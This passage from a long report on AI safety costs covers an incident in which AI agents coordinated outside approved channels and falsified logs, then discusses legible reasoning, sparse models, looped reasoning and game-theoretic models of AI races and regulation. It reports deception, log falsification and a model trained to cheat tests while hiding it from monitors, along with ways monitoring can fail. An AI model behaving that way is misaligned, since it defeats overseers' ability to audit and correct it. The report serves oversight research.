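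Each of these agents had a whole task to do by itself rather than serving as a component of a restricted system, and the investigation didn't assess OpenAI's safeguards. But the incident is a real example of the missing rule in Spera's model. The design gave the agents no route to one another, so a calculation based on it would have treated each agent separately. An auditor who looked only at the approved channels would have found no messages between them. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents together reached goals that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone.

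The agents did leave extensive records, but these were hard to audit. The investigators had about 1.2 million entries from the main channel and some 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. No person could read all this in the six days the investigators spent at OpenAI, so they had AI agents read it for them, using roughly $400,000 worth of computing. These agents produced more than a thousand pages of analysis and made errors that the investigators sometimes took a while to notice. These agents also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident, and Wijk and colleagues couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

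In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified the log. The investigators found only small experiments that were easy to spot, but they noted that more careful falsification would have been harder to detect. A log is therefore much better evidence if the components it describes cannot alter it.

Even so, the messages were text, and the investigators could trace many of them to the agents that wrote and read them. They reconstructed much of what the agents did and why, and said AI assistance made this possible in the time available. A full investigation would also examine whether particular training runs had caused the behaviour and whether the developer's remedies would work. According to The Decoder, METR acknowledges that such an investigation could take weeks or months.

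One of the investigators' methods would suit a much smaller system. To check how complete their transcripts were, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had produced each one. The kitchenware company could similarly trace a random sample of its payments and outgoing emails back through the logs to the component responsible. A payment with no matching instruction would reveal a gap in the records or a way of making payments that the designers didn't know about.

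## Does readable reasoning cost capability?

Investigators could reconstruct much of the attack on Hugging Face because the agents had written their messages and reasoning in words. Most leading models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. If a model could work better or more cheaply without a written chain of thought, a developer that insisted on readable reasoning would be at a disadvantage to rivals that didn't.

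### Why a cost seems likely

A language model represents each word as a long list of numbers, called activations, which a stack of layers then transforms. Training adjusts the layers so that the model predicts text well and gets answers right. It doesn't reward the model for using human concepts, so a single number may represent a mixture of ideas or a pattern that has no name. Ngo's objection to interfaces that people must understand rests on a similar idea.

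Words also carry much less information than activations. If a model picks each token from a vocabulary of 100,000, one token carries at most log₂ 100,000 ≈ 17 bits. If the activations behind it are 4,096 16-bit numbers, they could hold 65,536 bits, nearly 4,000 times as many. The model surely doesn't use all that capacity, but a token is still a very short summary of the computation that produced it.

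*The Latent Space* (2026), a survey of models that reason in activations, argues that written reasoning is often redundant and that language forces it into a single sequence. It describes COCONUT, an experimental system in which one list of numbers could represent several lines of reasoning at once. Such a system might consider three suppliers together, whereas a model that reasons in words has to discuss them one at a time.

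### Why the cost isn't inevitable

Written reasoning can also make a model more capable. Nearly all current language models are transformers, in which results from the upper layers can return to the lower layers only as text. A transformer with 50 layers can perform roughly 50 steps in sequence before it produces a token. If it writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning before answering, the limit rises to about 50,000 steps. In long calculations, the model therefore uses its chain of thought to help find the answer.

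Readable steps also help a checker find mistakes. Suppose the bid component writes that boxes cost €42 per hundred, so 10,000 boxes cost €420,000. A person or another model can see that the component treated the price per hundred as a price per box, and that the correct total is €4,200. If the component gave only the total, the checker would have to go back to the bid and repeat the calculation.

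### Solutions that a weaker model can check

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI researchers measured a trade-off between accuracy and readability on primary-school mathematics problems. When they rewarded a model only for correct answers, it became much more accurate, but its solutions grew longer, solved the same problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. The researchers then gave people 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was right. The judges made nearly twice as many errors on these solutions as on less heavily optimised ones, according to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024).

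To keep the solutions readable, Kirchner and colleagues trained two models against each other. A large model, the prover, wrote solutions, and a verifier with about a thousandth of its training compute judged whether they were correct. The prover earned rewards for convincing the verifier, half the time with correct solutions (its helpful role) and half the time with wrong ones (its sneaky role). Before each round, the researchers trained a verifier on solutions from earlier rounds, including the sneaky ones, so a trick that had worked once tended to stop working.

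After several rounds, people could judge the helpful solutions as accurately as those the model wrote before this training. But the model had gained only half as much accuracy as the one trained purely for correctness. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the final scores as 60% for this model and 80% for the other. Kirchner and colleagues called this loss a "legibility tax".

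Solutions written for a small model were also easier for people to check, which is encouraging because the human judges took no part in the training. However, the method depended on the difference in size between the two models. Results were similar when the verifier had between about 1/1,000 and 1/60 of the prover's compute. With 1/10,000, training became unstable and produced weak, unclear solutions. With a verifier as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a very small verifier can't check the solutions, and that a prover can too easily predict the mistakes of a verifier its own size, but they couldn't rule out badly chosen training settings.

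They also thought they might have overestimated the tax, because the prover had to find the answer and explain it in the same text, whereas someone who has just solved a hard problem doesn't usually hand in the rough notes. They suggested letting one model solve the problem by any method and training another to turn the result into a clear solution.

Kim and Lee trained a small model, the seven-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, to solve problems, then trained a translator to rewrite its solutions for a weaker verifier. On 1,024 test problems, the solver got 57.0% right and the translated solutions 56.9%. A single model trained to be both correct and checkable got only 22.3%. That comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of separating the solver from the translator, because the single model had no room to reason before it wrote its solution. Kim and Lee acknowledge that this could be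 a main cause of its low score. The translations became shorter and more structured, but Kim and Lee didn't test whether people found them easier to check.

Translation almost removed the loss of accuracy, but it requires running a second model. The solver and the translator could each write up to 2,048 tokens, so a translation as long as the original would double the text generated. In the terms used for the purchasing system, the tax moves from performance to computing.

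The translated solution also shows only that the answer is right, and the solver may have reached it in a different way. This hardly matters in mathematics, where a proof is valid however it was found, but it does matter when choosing a supplier. If a hidden instruction in a bid made the solver choose supplier C, a translator could still write a plausible case for C from the prices and delivery dates. A manager could check every statement in it without discovering the real reason for the choice.

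### Models with most connections removed

Researchers have also tried to make the computation inside a model readable. In an ordinary transformer, nearly all the weights, which set the strength of the connections between its parts, are nonzero. Each part affects many others, so its role is hard to isolate. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained models at OpenAI with most of the weights forced to zero, as described in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

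The models learned to predict Python code. Gao and colleagues tested them on 20 simple choices, such as whether to close quoted text with a single or double quotation mark. For each choice, they removed as much of the model as they could while keeping its performance on that choice above a fixed standard. They call the remaining part a circuit. When sparse and ordinary models had the same overall prediction error, the circuits in the sparse models were about a sixteenth the size of those in the ordinary models.

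The circuit for quotation marks had nine connections. One unit detected an opening mark, another recorded whether it was single or double, and a later part of the model copied that record to where the quotation had to close. In a different circuit, the model measured how deeply lists were nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. The researchers realised that a very long list would dilute the average. When they tried one, the model closed the list wrongly, and so did ordinary models of similar ability, so the readable circuit had helped them find a fault in models they couldn't read.

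Sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to train and run as ordinary models of comparable capability. In the supplier example, the computing for each purchase would cost €1,000 to €10,000 instead of €10. Engineers could reduce some of this inefficiency, since many units in the sparse models end up doing nothing and current software handles scattered zeros poorly. But Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to approach the efficiency of ordinary ones.

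When Gao and colleagues removed more connections from models of a fixed total size, the circuits became simpler but the predictions got worse. Enlarging a model while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same improved both its predictions and the readability of its circuits. However, they had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They next hope to build a series of readable models up to the level of GPT-3, which dates from 2020.

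Human effort is also a limit. The team spent about a working day on each of the three circuits it examined closely, which it had chosen because they seemed simple. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a large fraction of the weights in sparse models can be explained individually, unlike those in ordinary models. This makes it more plausible that software could do much of the explaining, but it doesn't reduce the compute needed to run the model.

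A developer could instead keep the ordinary model and train a sparse one to imitate its internal computation. Customers would keep using the ordinary model at its full capability, and auditors would study the sparse one. Gao and colleagues linked two small models this way, layer by layer. When they changed the sparse model's internal representation of a quotation mark from double to single and made the corresponding change in the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to write a single mark. To save computing, a developer could build the sparse copy only for an important kind of behaviour, such as deception. Auditors would then need evidence that the copy matched the original on that behaviour. So far the method has only preliminary results on very small models.

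### The price of written reasoning

Keeping a chain of thought readable is a far smaller burden. The monitorability tax that Guan and colleagues described is the extra computing a smaller, easier-to-monitor model needs to match a larger one. The amount depends on the task and the available models, but a developer can supply it without inventing a new kind of model.

In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) measured a similar trade-off within a single model. They trained OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B to reach correct answers with less text. On a set of difficult science questions, its average chain of thought shrank from 71 sentences to 24. Another AI model rated how complete and understandable the reasoning was on a scale from 0 to 4, based on the approach in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025). The score fell from 3.79 to 3.48,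 a fairly small loss of readability for a two-thirds cut in text.

Anwar and colleagues then tried to recover that loss with a reward for informative reasoning. The model writes several chains of thought for the same question *x*. If one of them, *z*, leads to the output *o*, its reward is

(1/|*o*|) × [log P(*o* | *x*, *z*) − log P̄(*o* | *x*)],

where |*o*| is the length of the output and P̄ is the average probability of that output across all the chains written for the question. Suppose the output is the single token "B", for supplier B, and its probability is 0.8 after one chain and 0.2 after each of three others. The average is 0.35, so the first chain earns log₂(0.8 / 0.35) ≈ 1.2 bits. If the chains were so vague that "B" was equally likely after all of them, the reward would be zero.

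This reward alone could encourage a private code, in which an innocent phrase came to mean "choose B". The researchers therefore penalised the model for changing the outputs that followed a given chain. They also concentrated the training on the least informative chains, where a monitor is most likely to miss something.

On the science questions, this training restored 56% of the lost readability score while keeping 80% of the reduction in tokens. The average chain grew from 24 sentences in the compressed version to 35, still only half as long as the original. On a harder mathematics test, the training restored just 24% of the lost readability score and kept 73% of the reduction in tokens. Accuracy on that test and on a broad set of exam questions stayed the same or improved.

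Further gains in readability may require more added text. When Anwar and colleagues applied the same training to the original, uncompressed model, its average chain grew from 71 to 115 sentences. The share of chains with at least one passage that clearly affected the final answer rose only from 41.9% to 45.5%, a difference within the margin of error. This share is a different measure from the readability score, but the result suggests that a developer can end up generating a lot of extra text that is of little use to a monitor.

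In another of their experiments, readability and performance improved together. The researchers had trained a small model to pass the programming tests it could see while hiding its cheating from a monitor. The model cheated on 86.3% of problems and solved 11.2% correctly, and the monitor caught only 1.4% of the cheating. After the readability training, the model cheated on 26.6% and solved 48.6% correctly. The monitor caught 37.4% of the remaining cheating and wrongly flagged 3.9% of the honest programs. The monitor's score on the measure Guan and colleagues use rose from about 0.01 to 0.36, compared with 0.25 for random guessing.

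The result is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers had deliberately impaired the model first, and the training mainly restored its existing ability to write correct programs. Anwar and colleagues note that nobody has yet shown whether the method works on problems that arise naturally in stronger agents.

### Reasoning in internal states

A developer could avoid the limits of language with latent reasoning, in which a model feeds its activations back into its own layers without turning them into words. According to *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* (2026), existing methods typically use only around ten internal steps in place of a written chain, so they take less compute to run. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) warned that such models limit how much of their reasoning people can see, even if nobody trains them to hide it. It suggested studying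 hybrids that reason partly internally and partly in words.

The looped transformer, one possible hybrid, sends activations through the same block of layers several times before producing the next token. Kahn (2026) writes in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future …* that studies have shown looped transformers matching standard ones with 50% to 90% less computing. If that held for a leading model, a developer that refused to use loops would need two to ten times as much computing for the same performance. But Kahn doesn't name the studies or say how large their models were, so the figure is weak evidence of how much computing a leading developer would save.

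The question became practical in September 2026, when the technology publication The Information reported that OpenAI had used loops in part of GPT-6 Astra. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the company cared deeply about monitoring chains of thought, and he and his colleagues said they had limited the loops to keep the reasoning legible. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* summarises him as saying that Astra's hidden serial depth is not substantially greater than that of GPT-4, a 2023 model.

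Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* proposes a way to measure opaque serial depth, which is roughly the number of steps a model can perform in sequence without writing anything down. In a simplified example, a 60-layer transformer that runs a block of 20 layers three times performs 40 + 3 × 20 = 100 layers' worth of steps before each token, the same as an ordinary 100-layer transformer. Looping layers and adding layers can therefore both hide more of the reasoning. A limit on opaque serial depth would treat the two designs alike, whereas a ban on loops would rule out only the looped one.

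OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The two models also differ in other ways, including their training, so the loops may not be responsible. Pachocki expects that monitoring could become harder for reasons unrelated to architecture.

OpenAI describes Astra as the most capable model it has broadly deployed, but outsiders also can't tell how much the loops contributed to its abilities without a version that has the same training and no loops. Nothing made public about Astra so far shows that internal reasoning gives a capability advantage at that scale. Pachocki promised more details about the architecture later. If his account is right, Astra still does most of its long reasoning in words, so its success is also evidence that a leading model can keep much of its reasoning readable.

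A developer might hide a model's reasoning even without such an advantage. Kahn points out that hidden reasoning makes it harder for competitors to train a cheaper model on the text of a better one. But a developer can get much of that protection by withholding the chain of thought from customers while still reading it itself. The safety researchers he interviewed worried less about Astra than about other companies copying the technique and taking it much further.

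### What happens as models grow

None of the costs above was measured on a leading 2026 model, and they may not all change in the same direction as models improve. Legibility training may become harder if models improve while their human readers do not. Kirchner and colleagues found that it failed when the verifier was too weak, and the gap between a future model and its human checkers might be as large. One could try a series of verifiers, each somewhat weaker than the last, but the Kirchner experiments don't show that clarity would survive several such steps.

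The cost of a readable chain of thought may rise for a different reason. A larger model can do more computation per token, so it needs less text for a given task. The developer would then be paying for text that the model no longer needs, only to help a monitor. Harder tasks would still need long chains, and those are often the tasks where monitoring matters most. The finding by Guan and colleagues about smaller models fits this explanation, but it doesn't establish how large the cost will be for models several times the size of today's.

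A divided purchasing system needs less readability than any of these methods is designed to provide. The contract component can reason however works best, as long as it returns a list of dates that the purchasing manager can read. If it would have produced that list anyway, the requirement barely reduces capability. Exchanging activations instead might preserve details that the list leaves out, but none of these experiments compares the two kinds of message, so any estimate of the capability lost by requiring readable messages between components is still an assumption. The more demanding methods become relevant when an auditor wants to know why a component made its choice.

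## When does a safety cost decide a race?

Suppose two developers sell AI agents, and buyers rate the agents on a single scale. The leader's agent scores 100 and its rival's scores 92. If the leader adopts a restriction that lowers its agent's score by 5%, the agent drops to 95 and stays ahead. If the restriction lowers the score by 12%, the agent drops to 88 and falls behind. The two agents tie if the reduction is 8%. The leader could accept a 12% reduction and stay ahead of a rival scoring 60, but even a 2% reduction would put it behind a rival scoring 99.

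If both agents improve by 2% a month, then without the restriction the rival is about four months behind. The 12% restriction sets the leader back about six and a half months, putting it a little over two months behind the rival.

In this example the rival does nothing in response. A real rival might drop its own safeguards to catch up, or it might slow down too once it is no longer under pressure. Economists and AI researchers have built formal models of such responses. Most are about how fast developers go and how much they spend on safety, and none includes a choice between a unified agent and a divided one. The models apply to restricted systems only to the extent that a restriction causes delay or reduces performance.

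### Spending a lead on safety

Much of the later work starts from a model that Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published in 2016. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes it as a game that competing teams play once. Each team has a capability, which sets how fast it could build a transformative AI if it took no precautions. Each team then chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team wins safely, where *e* (enmity) measures how much a team minds losing.

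Take two teams that know each other's capability, with the leader ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can win only by choosing less than *s* − Δ, so winning is worth at most *s* − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The follower therefore accepts defeat as long as

*s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

With a lead of 0.3 and *e* = 1, which makes losing as bad as a disaster, the leader can stay ahead with a safety level of at most 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70%. If *e* is 0.5, the maximum safety level rises to 0.6, and the chance falls to 40%. If *e* is 0.3 or less, the leader can be completely safe. A developer can therefore be safer when its lead is larger or its rivals mind losing less.

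The model also strangely implies that risk can rise when teams know more about their own progress or one another's. If a team knows exactly how close its rival is, it also knows how much safety it has to give up to win. *AI arms race*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, objects that teams in the model choose their safety level once and keep it until one finishes. A real laboratory might spend much more on safety if its leaders came to believe that their current work could cause a catastrophe. This objection is serious, and later models that let firms change course reach a different conclusion about information.

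### More competitors

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that each divide limited resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety makes the AGI less likely to cause a catastrophe but delays its arrival. In the model, when more firms share a fixed pool of resources, each puts a larger fraction of its share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

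If there are more than a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though each expects to lose more from AGI than it gains. This can be rational. Suppose, for illustration, that AGI has a 60% chance of causing a catastrophe in which every firm loses 100, and that otherwise the winner gains 50. Even a firm that is certain to win has an expected payoff of 0.4 × 50 − 0.6 × 100 = −40. But if four rivals are going ahead anyway, a firm that stays out has an expected payoff of −60. Joining gives it a one-in-five chance of winning, which adds 0.4 × 50 / 5 = 4 and raises its expected payoff to −56. Joining is therefore the better choice, provided it doesn't make the catastrophe much more likely.

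Extra resources always bring AGI closer, but their effect on safety also depends on the number of firms. In a market with few firms, they can make AGI safer because each firm has more to spend on both speed and safety, but in a crowded market they make it more dangerous. A government that restricts computing power could therefore do harm when there are few firms.

The model implies that if one company convincingly commits to going slower and spending more on safety, its competitors should slow down too, which can leave everyone better off. This reading of the model comes from UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work.

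### How much one developer's restraint achieves

Gan (2026) tries to quantify this in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. In the model, three laboratories each choose what share of their computing to devote to making AI more capable. The model covers the period between an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory wants to survive, to finish early, and to win a commercial prize, which is more likely to go to whoever finishes sooner. A catastrophe at any laboratory destroys the value of all three.

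| Scenario | Computing spent on capability | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two laboratories race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three laboratories race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five laboratories race | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three race, with timing half as decisive for the prize | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| Common rule that may add up to 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
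| Common rule with no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The difference comes from what each laboratory counts. Slowing down by a month reduces the cumulative risk, and a laboratory accepts the delay only if the reduction is large enough. In a race, the required reduction is

*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*,

where *N* is the number of laboratories, *r* is the monthly discount rate, *κ* measures how much an earlier finish improves the odds of winning, and *π* is the prize's share of the industry's total value. With *N* = 3, *r* = 0.25%, *κ* = 0.075 and *π* = 0.5, this comes to about 8.3% a month. Under a common rule it is only *r*, or 0.25%, because everyone slows together and no laboratory loses ground to another.

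If one laboratory alone cuts its share to the 0.06% that would be best for all three, its rivals cut theirs from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about 27% of the reduction that the same cut would achieve if it applied to all three. Gan is also less sure than Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that rivals will follow. When one of *N* laboratories slows slightly, the others slow too only if the prize is more than *N*(*N* − 2) times what each laboratory is worth without it. That is more than three times for three laboratories and more than eight times for four. If the prize is smaller, the others speed up.

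These figures describe a scenario. The 75% chance of catastrophe is a judgment by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose *κ* so that racing laboratories would spend 50% on capability. The model therefore can't show that a commercial prize is why real companies move fast. When Gan started from 25% instead, a common rule reduced the chance to 3.8%, so acting together still helps under a much more optimistic assumption.

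In the model, better safety work leads laboratories to go faster. When Gan made safety research 25% more productive, the chance of catastrophe at the old speed fell from 75% to 63%. But the laboratories then raised their spending on capability from 50% to 61%, which brought the chance back up to 66%. A restricted design that made AI safer might have a similar effect if developers responded by moving faster.

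### Can rivals see restraint?

Firms in Gan's model choose one speed for the whole period, but in Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms can change speed at any time, anywhere from a pause to full speed. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate *g*, slower than full speed. Whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm's profits grow at rate *α* with its own progress and shrink at rate *β* with its rival's.

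In the simplest version, the risk *λ* is constant once the leader is ahead of safety. If

*λ* < (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*),

the extra profit from racing outweighs the danger even when both firms race, and they can't sustain a slower pace. If *λ* > (1 − *g*)*α*, a leader does better by slowing down even when its rival keeps racing, so racing at every stage can't last. In between, what each firm does depends on what it expects of the other. With *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the limits are 0.5 and 1. At a risk of 0.9, both firms would be better off keeping pace with safety, but a firm that expects its rival to race will race too, because slowing down would buy it only a brief spell of safety and cost it the lead.

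In that middle range, the firms can keep each other in check by threatening to race if the other one does. The threat works only if each firm finds out in time that the other has started racing, so Fudenberg and Koh add a delay between building a model and releasing it, during which the rival can't see it. If the delay is too long, a firm can secretly gain enough of a lead to make cheating worthwhile, and the agreement collapses. Knowing more about a rival made the race more dangerous in Armstrong's model, but it makes restraint easier here because the firms can respond to what they learn.

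This is a particular problem for restricted systems. A competitor can buy the divided purchasing system and test whether the bid component has no access to the bank, but it can't easily check whether the developer's own engineers are using an unrestricted agent to build the next version. Faster progress on safety (a higher *g*) lowers both limits, which makes restraint easier to sustain but doesn't rule out a race.

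### Is there one prize for the first?

The closer a race is to winner-takes-all, the smaller the safety cost that can decide it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models the extreme case, in which the winner takes everything. The players in this model race as though there were no danger, however large the catastrophe might be. The paper argues that a country will dismantle its safeguards to go faster when it sees coming second as an infinite loss.

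Commercial races are usually less winner-take-all. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) lists what the first company might gain: reputation, data, hardware, talented staff, and customers who would find it expensive to switch. These are valuable, but a rival can still recruit staff and win customers a year later, and it might also learn from the leader's mistakes.

In Gan's formula for the prize, which describes a softer contest, each month of delay from a safety tax divides a laboratory's odds against a rival by about 1.08. Three laboratories that finish together each have a 33% chance of winning. If a restriction delays one of them by two months and the others don't react, its chance falls to 30%. A 12-month delay lowers it to 17%. The loss is real, but no single extra month decides the race, unlike in the example of the developers at 100 and 92.

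Buyers may also care about safety itself, but in Gan's model laboratories earn nothing from that preference. Suppose the restricted agent scores 88 and its rival 92, but being able to check what the agent did makes it worth 5% more to buyers. Its effective score is then 92.4, which puts it ahead again. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues more generally that competition doesn't always reduce safety, because liability, coordination and the benefits of reliable systems can change the outcome. Estimating how much extra buyers would pay for an auditable agent requires market evidence, because the figure is only an assumption in a race model.

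### When a weak rule reduces safety

Most AI products pass through more than one company. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a generalist, which builds a general-purpose model, and a specialist, which adapts it for a particular use. In the supplier example, the specialist is the firm that turns someone else's model into a purchasing system. A regulator first announces minimum levels of safety for one or both firms. The two firms then agree how to share the revenue, the generalist invests, and the specialist decides how much to add. If either walks away, both get nothing.

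In the simplest version, revenue rises with the safety of the finished product, and each extra point of safety costs a firm more than the last. Suppose each point brings in €10,000, which two firms share equally, and adding *x* points costs a firm €100*x*². Without regulation, each firm adds 25 points, so the product has 50 and each firm makes €250,000 − €62,500 = €187,500.

Now suppose the regulator requires the specialist to deliver at least 45 points of safety, fewer than the 50 the product already has. The generalist can then add nothing, because it knows the specialist must make up the difference. The specialist adds all 45 points at a cost of €202,500 and is left with €22,500, which is still better than dropping out. The generalist makes €225,000. The rule has reduced the product's safety from 50 to 45 and moved most of the profit to the generalist, which the rule doesn't cover.

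If the regulator instead requires 30 points from the generalist and 60 in the finished product, each firm adds 30. Each makes €300,000 − €90,000 = €210,000, more than with no regulation, and the product is safer. Both firms would have liked this arrangement from the start, but without a binding rule neither could count on the other to do its part.

Laufer and colleagues show that a weak rule on the specialist backfires in a wide range of cases, as long as the generalist would have invested something in safety voluntarily and the specialist was making a profit. They also simulate firms that invest in performance as well as safety. In one example with three specialists, a rule on the specialists alone made two of the three products less safe, while rules on both kinds of firm avoided this. The result depends on the rule being weak. In the invented example, a minimum of 60 points for the specialist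 alone would have raised safety.

The specialist sets many of the restrictions on a divided system, because it assigns the permissions and decides what information each component receives. If a law regulated only this work, the model's developer might spend less on making the model itself resist hostile instructions. The specialist that assembles the purchasing system would then need tighter restrictions to reach the same level of safety, and these would reduce the system's performance.

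### The case against racing

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) rejects the idea that self-interest requires countries to race. It begins with the case for racing, which treats the situation as a prisoner's dilemma. The numbers below are payoffs, with country A's first.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

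A and B each get more by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 2. Each would have gotten 3 if neither had raced.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this understates the dangers. A race makes it more likely that a misaligned AI takes over or that someone misuses an obedient one. Racing might also provoke a war, since a country that expects to lose has a reason to attack first, and better surveillance could expose the submarines that deter a nuclear strike. Technical work on alignment would address only the danger of a misaligned AI taking over. Racing also harms that work, because if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI before the next replaces it. Tests that reveal a dangerous system are also of little use to a country that has decided it can't stop.

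They therefore lower the payoff from 2 to 1 when both countries race. This alone doesn't change the answer, because racing still gives A 4 instead of 3 if B holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if B races. Reversing the conclusion also requires doubting that winning is worth so much, which they do. An AI 15 generations ahead of its rivals might allow a country to dominate them, but a lead of one generation probably wouldn't, and larger leads are hard to keep. Rivals can steal a model, train their own on its answers, or sabotage the data centre it runs in.

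Suppose these doubts reduce the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 2. If *q* is the chance that B races, A can expect 2 − *q* from racing and 3 − 3*q* from holding back, so A should race only if it thinks B is more than 50% likely to race. The dilemma is then a problem of trust, which an agreement or a credible signal could solve. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may make sense against an opponent who is certain to race, but think this certainty is implausible, partly because each side's behaviour influences the other's.

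The best reply is that no agreement would hold. The post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who argued in 2024 that once both governments took AGI seriously, they would also see that "being months behind on AGI could mean being permanently left behind". In his view, either government could break an arms-control treaty too easily and would gain too much by doing so. If he is right, *q* in the calculation above would be close to 1 even if both governments signed a treaty.

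This reply assumes that a few months' lead can last and that a country could get away with cheating for long enough. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's points about theft and sabotage count most strongly against the first assumption. On the second, Fudenberg and Koh's results support Aschenbrenner if progress stays hidden for a long time and the danger is moderate, but they support his opponents if inspectors can detect a breach quickly or if both sides believe the danger is severe.

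The argument about permanent defeat is much weaker for ordinary products, because a company can win back customers it has lost. For most restricted systems, then, it applies only if the restrictions also slow the developer's own research.

### Rules that bind every competitor

If a rule imposes the 12% restriction on both developers, their scores fall to 88 and about 81. The leader keeps its lead, so the restriction no longer affects who wins. But the rule has to cover everyone close enough to benefit from ignoring it. A foreign developer at 90 that ignored it would overtake both. The same rule can also lower developers' scores by different amounts. If the rival sells mostly narrow products and loses only 2%, it ends up at about 90 and takes the lead. Companies may still have a selfish reason to ask for common rules, which, as UChicago Harris points out, relieve them of the pressure to sacrifice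 safety to keep up.

In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) believed that safer designs, including a form of open agency, could not compete with opaque models that had more computing power. They therefore proposed that a single international institution develop advanced AI, with a ban on large training runs everywhere else. The institution would work on bounded and interpretable designs, while narrow AI could continue to flourish outside it. They stated in a footnote, without measurements, that the safer designs would lose, and acknowledged that they had little evidence for such designs. They also set aside the question of whether governments would agree to the ban.

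Existing rules are far more modest. On 29 September 2026, the US president and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. As Gan describes it, each company promises internal controls that monitor what its models can do, a team that checks the controls, an outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee the results. The accord is voluntary, has no penalties, and doesn't require companies to publish the audits, though its text says it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time.

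Gan concludes that the accord won't slow the race, because it leaves each company free to choose its speed. It could still reduce risk by making companies do more safety work. In the model, raising the share of computing that every laboratory uses for safety from 5% to 25% cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 54%, even though the laboratories then race harder. Adding a common limit on speed cuts it to about 4%. However, an agreement on speed might conflict with competition law, because rivals who agree to hold back a product can look like a cartel. Lawyers have raised this concern even about the accord's regular meetings to set safety standards.

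Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has legally required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties by demanding information, ordering a company to restrict or withdraw a model, and imposing fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act applies to anyone who sells in the EU, so a developer that sells there can't avoid its costs by moving abroad. It also places duties on companies that build products for uses it lists as high-risk, including keeping automatic records and making human oversight possible, but those duties don't apply yet.

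Laws requiring outside audits have been harder to pass. California's bill SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to hire an independent auditor every year, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

None of these measures requires a restricted architecture. A company can satisfy the accord or the EU's rules for general-purpose models with a single unified agent if it does the tests and keeps the controls. A rule that required a restricted architecture would have to be much more specific, for example by forbidding any agent that reads outside documents from also making payments.

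An audit rule could still favour restricted systems without mentioning them. Suppose every developer has to pass an audit, and the work sets a unified agent back by the equivalent of 6% of its performance but a divided one by only 1%. The rival at 92 drops to 86.5. The leader, which also loses 12% to its restriction, drops to 100 × 0.88 × 0.99 = 87.1 and narrowly keeps its lead. This result holds only if auditing sets a divided system back that much less, and nobody has measured the difference.

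## What happened when AI companies held back?

Anyone who models a race between AI developers needs a figure for how far a restriction sets a developer back, and usually has to assume one. In 2026, two leading developers held back publicly, so their customers and rivals could react. Anthropic refused to let the US military use its model for two purposes. OpenAI twice stopped training its most capable models and then cancelled a release. Anthropic also withdrew a promise to stop if its safeguards fell behind. Neither company replaced a unified agent with a divided system, so these cases are evidence of how a market responds to restraint, but not of how well a divided system performs.

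### Anthropic's promise to pause

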